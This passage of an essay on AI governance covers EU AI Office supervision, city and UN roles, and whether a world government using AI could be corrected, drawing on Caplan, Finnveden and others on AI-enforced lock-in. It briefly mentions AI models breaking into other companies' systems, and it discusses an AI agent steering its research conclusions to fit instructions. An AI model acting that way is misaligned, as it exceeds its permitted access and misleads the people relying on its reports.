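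The amendment also moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. When one company builds both a general-purpose model and a product based on it, the AI Office now generally supervises both, so the company doesn't have to deal with one regulator for its model and up to 27 others for its chatbot. National authorities still supervise areas such as law enforcement, border control and finance. The change also reflects experience with European privacy law, under which the authority in a company's European home country takes the lead. That made Ireland responsible for many of the largest American technology companies, and critics complained for years that it acted too slowly.

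### Cities

City governments mostly regulate their own use of AI. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other departments from using facial recognition, and other cities followed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had sometimes asked other police forces to run the searches for them. A city's ban is therefore hard to enforce when its neighbours allow the technology.

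Since 2023, New York City has required private employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or staff in the city to get a yearly outside audit for racial and sex bias and publish a summary. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and identified one violation, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible ones. The city had the authority to regulate hiring software but too little expertise to do it well, a disadvantage of small jurisdictions that cheaper AI might reduce.

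### The United Nations

No world body can inspect an AI developer, fine it or stop a training run. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of AI's risks and opportunities that cannot prescribe policy. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, and scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against them.

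Other UN bodies have no more power over developers. The International Telecommunication Union writes voluntary technical standards, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is not binding. The Security Council could in principle order every state to restrict dangerous AI, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and the UN, has drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it and has no inspectors.

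### Spillovers and politics

The spillover test, which matches each power to the people it affects, fits current law well at the bottom and badly at the top:

| Power | What the test suggests | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Cities, with national protection for minorities | Mostly cities and states | National law above a European minimum |
| Hiring software | No clear answer | Mostly cities and states, under general federal discrimination law | Common rules, mostly national enforcement |
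| The most capable models | A world body for dangerous training | State safety laws and White House reviews | The Commission, for models on the European market |

The Commission's control over general-purpose models fits the test better than American state laws do, because a failure in one member country could harm people in all of them. But the Commission's main sanction is to keep a model off the European market, and a developer that trained a dangerous model elsewhere and used it only internally might never need to sell it in Europe. American export rules on chips reach further into other countries, but one government writes them in its own interest.

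Politics explains the American pattern better than spillovers between states do. In June, Trahan backed a three-year bar on state laws on AI development. In November, she backed a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Over those months, the harm a frontier model could do to people in other states had not shrunk, but her party had won the House. Cases of AI models breaking into other companies' systems had also become a public issue, which increased demand for strict rules from any government willing to pass them. States regulate frontier models mainly because Congress hasn't, and a single party can often pass a law in California or New York when it couldn't in Washington.

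The parties' usual positions on states' rights don't predict their views on which level of government should regulate AI. Republicans have often defended the states against the federal government, but a Republican president is trying to stop states from regulating AI. Companies and safety groups tend to favour whichever level they expect to give them the rules they want. If a future Congress proposed very strict rules, the industry might prefer state regulation.

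Military AI departs most clearly from the test. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty doesn't cover national defence. An arms race in AI could harm far more foreigners than any hiring software, but national governments have kept control of military AI because none wants outsiders to regulate its defences.

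## Whether a bad world government could be corrected

A world government that prevented wars and caught every illegal training run could still make serious mistakes or end up ruled by a tyrant. Today, other countries help correct bad governments. They can defeat one in war, take in the people who flee it, or show its citizens that another system works better. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to do these things.

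### Successors and foreign examples

The economist Bryan Caplan develops this argument in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He describes totalitarian regimes as those that try to remake human nature by force. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable.

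Caplan thinks the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while their policies starved millions. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control. Caplan thinks the most important reason for these reforms was that senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

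A regime can hide this by sealing its borders, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind in technology, and its neighbours may become strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian world state could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it, and its future leaders would never see a better system.

Technology could also solve a dictator's succession problem. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would add much, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret sceptics within the party were a greater danger to such regimes. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify them, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

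Caplan guesses there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. He must therefore think the chance of a single world state is no more than about 20 percent, since 25 percent of 20 percent is 5 percent.

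Caplan admits that these guesses rest on little historical evidence, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case. The forum post *Singleton* draws the opposite lesson from similar examples, that dictatorships are not very stable. But those dictatorships had neighbours, so the post suggests studying isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign contact in the 1630s and stayed in power for over 200 years. Provinces with their own armies overthrew them in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived. This fits Caplan's argument fairly well, although the shoguns were not totalitarian and let local lords govern much of the country.

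A reader of Caplan's 2005 Econlib summary of the chapter replied that a world government would lack the foreign enemy that aspiring dictators use to justify emergency powers. That would help, but they could use a terrorist attack or an AI disaster as an excuse instead.

### Institutions that do not drift

Caplan was writing about governments staffed by people. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years unless something outside it intervened. Human institutions change because people die and their successors want different things. An AI institution could keep many identical copies of its goals, compare them and repair any that had changed. If it faced a question its founders had never considered, it could restart a stored copy of the original system and ask it how to interpret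 the rules.

Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in any year. An institution with a single copy has a 63 percent chance of losing its goals within a century. If it keeps five copies and restores any that disagree with the majority, it fails only if at least three are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000 per year. This assumes the copies fail independently. If the original training gave every copy the same flaw, comparing them would not remove it.

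*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the idea to a regime's supporters. Rulers can never be sure that human followers will stay loyal, but they could copy loyal AI systems exactly, much as religions have copied their scriptures.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure. A regime can't frighten an AI agent with prison or win it over with patriotism, and automation will leave more citizens unemployed and discontented. This disagreement is mainly about alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors assume people will eventually solve this problem. If the problem isn't solved, a dictator might lose power to the AI, but that wouldn't necessarily make anyone else freer.

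### The chance of recovery

If a world government began as a democracy and had a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63 percent. The legal scholar Ilya Somin uses this example in an essay for the Cato Institute but gives the risk as 37 percent, which is the chance that the government stays democratic throughout.

The harm also depends on how soon people can restore democracy. If f is the yearly chance of losing it and r is the yearly chance of getting it back, the world spends a share f/(f + r) of its time under dictatorship in the long run. With f at 1 percent, the results are:

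| Yearly chance of recovery (r) | Average length of a dictatorship | Share of time under dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 9% |
| 2% | 50 years | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 91% |
| 0 | Permanent | Eventually 100% |

If r is only 0.1 percent, making democracy ten times safer still leaves the world under dictatorship half the time. Caplan argues that a world government would have a very low r, so even an excellent constitution might not be enough.

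### Voters in a very large democracy

Somin also thinks people choose a government more carefully when they move than when they vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study politics, whereas emigrants get the government they choose. Nobody could emigrate from a world state. Somin concedes that it might open borders between its provinces, which would give many people more choice over local government than they have now.

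He also expects voter ignorance to get worse, because Americans would have to judge policies for Africa and China. Voters' incentive to inform themselves would hardly change, since one vote among 100 million already has almost no effect. The greater complexity of world politics is a better reason to worry.

Research on existing democracies suggests that large size has both advantages and drawbacks. Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte argued in *Size and Democracy* (1973) that citizens can control a small government more easily, but that it has less power over what matters to them. They concluded that no single size is best. In *Population and Politics* (2020), John Gerring and Wouter Veenendaal find that people in larger communities take part less and have fewer representatives per person, but that elections there are more competitive and power is less concentrated.

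The number of members in a national parliament tends to be about the cube root of the country's population. A world parliament for 8.2 billion people would then have roughly 2,000 members, each representing about 4 million people, while a member of the US House represents fewer than 800,000. Gerring and Veenendaal's results suggest that a world democracy might at least have strong opposition parties, but every large country they could study had foreign neighbours, which a world democracy would not have.

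### Hanson's worry about good government

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries about a world government that works well. *Dangers of Competent Governance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that governments used to run only a small part of life because they were bad at running more. Competition decided the rest, and societies with harmful customs tended to lose out. More capable governments can do without much of this competition, so a society's customs could become steadily more harmful without a rival society replacing it.

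Hanson is thinking partly of futarchy, his proposal for a government in which people choose a measure of success and betting markets predict which policies would improve it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy that aims to preserve itself and please its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. He is less worried about today's forms of government, because they would probably manage the world too badly to last. If AI made them more capable, that reason for worrying less would no longer hold.

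Hanson judges societies by whether they survive and grow, but a society can do both without its people living well. Competition can also select for ways of life that nobody would choose, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton. Hanson accepts that a powerful government with the right long-term goal might be the best way to prevent a collapse. His argument is strongest when nobody knows which goal is right, because a world government would have to commit everyone to a single goal.

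### Twenty experiments or one

Suppose each independent government has a 10 percent chance of finding a better institution, such as a fairer way to run elections. With twenty governments, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, and the others can then copy it. The same calculation applies to dangerous mistakes, which is why the least careful jurisdiction matters so much. But a mistake such as a bad school system harms only the country that makes it.

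The advantage shrinks if the governments all take advice from the same few AI models. If governments that share a model always reach the same result, the chances are:

| Source of ideas for the twenty governments | Chance that at least one finds the better institution |
|---|---|
| Each works independently | 88% |
| Four independent AI models, each advising five governments | 34% |
| One AI model advises all of them | 10% |

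Different models might also have the same blind spots. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that every model overlooks the better institution, and that otherwise each government has an even chance of finding it. Each government still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of them finds it cannot exceed 20 percent.

There is good evidence that language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

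Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' choices had been independent, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. The simulated share was about 20 percent, roughly what would be expected with five or six independent firms. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement was error.

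The evidence on new ideas is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that 25 models often gave similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas counted as similar under the original test. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, but they leave open whether the models are unusually uniform.

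Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two AI agents a question that 73 human teams had already studied, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In twenty attempts each, one agent used methods as varied as the human teams' and the other tried about three times as many analyses. But when the researchers told the second agent to look for evidence that immigration reduces support, the share of its reports reaching that conclusion rose from 10 to 90 percent, while its numerical estimates hardly changed. A world government that wrote the instructions for everyone's AI could therefore get the conclusions it wanted from research that looked diverse.

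### Europe after Rome

Europe is the best-known historical case for independent experiments. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe eventually grew rich because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire, whereas China repeatedly reunified. Koyama's *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021) traces the idea back to Montesquieu and Hume. European rulers were too weak to tax without bargaining with their nobles, and this bargaining helped create parliaments and made coups and revolts less common. A Cato Institute review of Scheidel's book emphasises that dissidents and investors could also move to another state. Columbus, for example, could ask the rulers of Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

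Critics point out that Europe was divided for over a thousand years before it industrialised, and that other divided regions, such as eighteenth-century India, did not industrialise first. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead largely because it had land in the Americas and accessible coal. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks division helped because European scholars shared a culture and exchanged letters across borders. If Mokyr is right, twenty governments that hid their results from one another would lose much of the benefit.

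Unity also had advantages. *Unified China and Divided Europe* argues that China's central government brought lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left the country more exposed to occasional disasters. Europe's competing states fought the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands.

Humanity might never recover from a war between states with nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he fears that people will exaggerate other dangers and create a world government in response. Somin thinks agreements among a few major powers could handle most global problems. A world government wouldn't end all war, since provinces could still rebel and factions could fight to control it.

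### Safeguards within one government

Supporters of a world government can reply that it could let its provinces experiment and copy what worked. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) studies a similar question about AI systems. If a good option does badly in its first few trials, people who share all their information may abandon it and never discover their mistake. Given enough time, separate groups are more likely to find the best option. But a single system can do as well if it deliberately tries uncertain options or combines many independent methods.

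This shows that a world government could learn well, but only if it wanted to. Hedden and Raghavan expect competitors to exploit whatever a shared system overlooks, but a world government would have no competitors. It might let provinces test different schools or taxes while forbidding any experiment that threatened its own power.

Term limits would force the changes of leadership that ended past tyrannies, but their record is poor when leaders want to stay. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that about a third of presidents who had reached the end of their terms since 2000 tried to remain in office. Courts rarely stopped them, and the attempts that failed were mainly defeated by popular resistance. Term limits would also achieve little if the same AI system served every new leader and kept enforcing the old policies.

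A right to secede from a world government could once again give people foreign examples to compare it with and somewhere to flee. Britain was able to leave the European Union because it had kept its own army, courts and tax offices. The Soviet constitution also gave its republics the right to leave, but when Lithuania declared independence in 1990, Moscow blockaded it, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius. Lithuania gained wide recognition only after a coup in Moscow failed that August. The coup failed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament.

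An interim charter, like the one proposed for a coalition of democracies, would make a government's authority expire on a fixed date. This is better than a promise to hold a review, because rulers who did nothing would lose their legal powers. But they might still refuse to leave office. According to Roman tradition, a board of ten men appointed to write laws stayed on after its term ended in 450 BC, and resigned only when the army and the common people withdrew from the city.

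In these cases, the safeguard worked when enough people disobeyed. With an automated army and police, a world government could ignore an election, a secession vote or an expired charter. Internal diversity would survive only as long as the government found it useful.

One remedy is to make the army's AI stop obeying a leader whose term has ended. The methods that Finnveden and his co-authors describe could preserve such a rule as reliably as they could preserve a tyranny. But anyone able to retrain the AI could remove the rule, so retraining would have to require the consent of several bodies, each with its own experts and AI. If nobody could change the rule, the founders' mistakes would become permanent too. It would therefore be safer to make permanent only the rules that keep change possible, such as elections and expiry dates.

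The other remedy is to let provinces keep their own armed forces and computing power. Japanese provinces used their own armed forces to overthrow the shogun. Keeping these forces would bring back some of the risk of war, however, and provinces strong enough to resist a tyrannical world government could also resist a legitimate one that tried to stop a dangerous training run.
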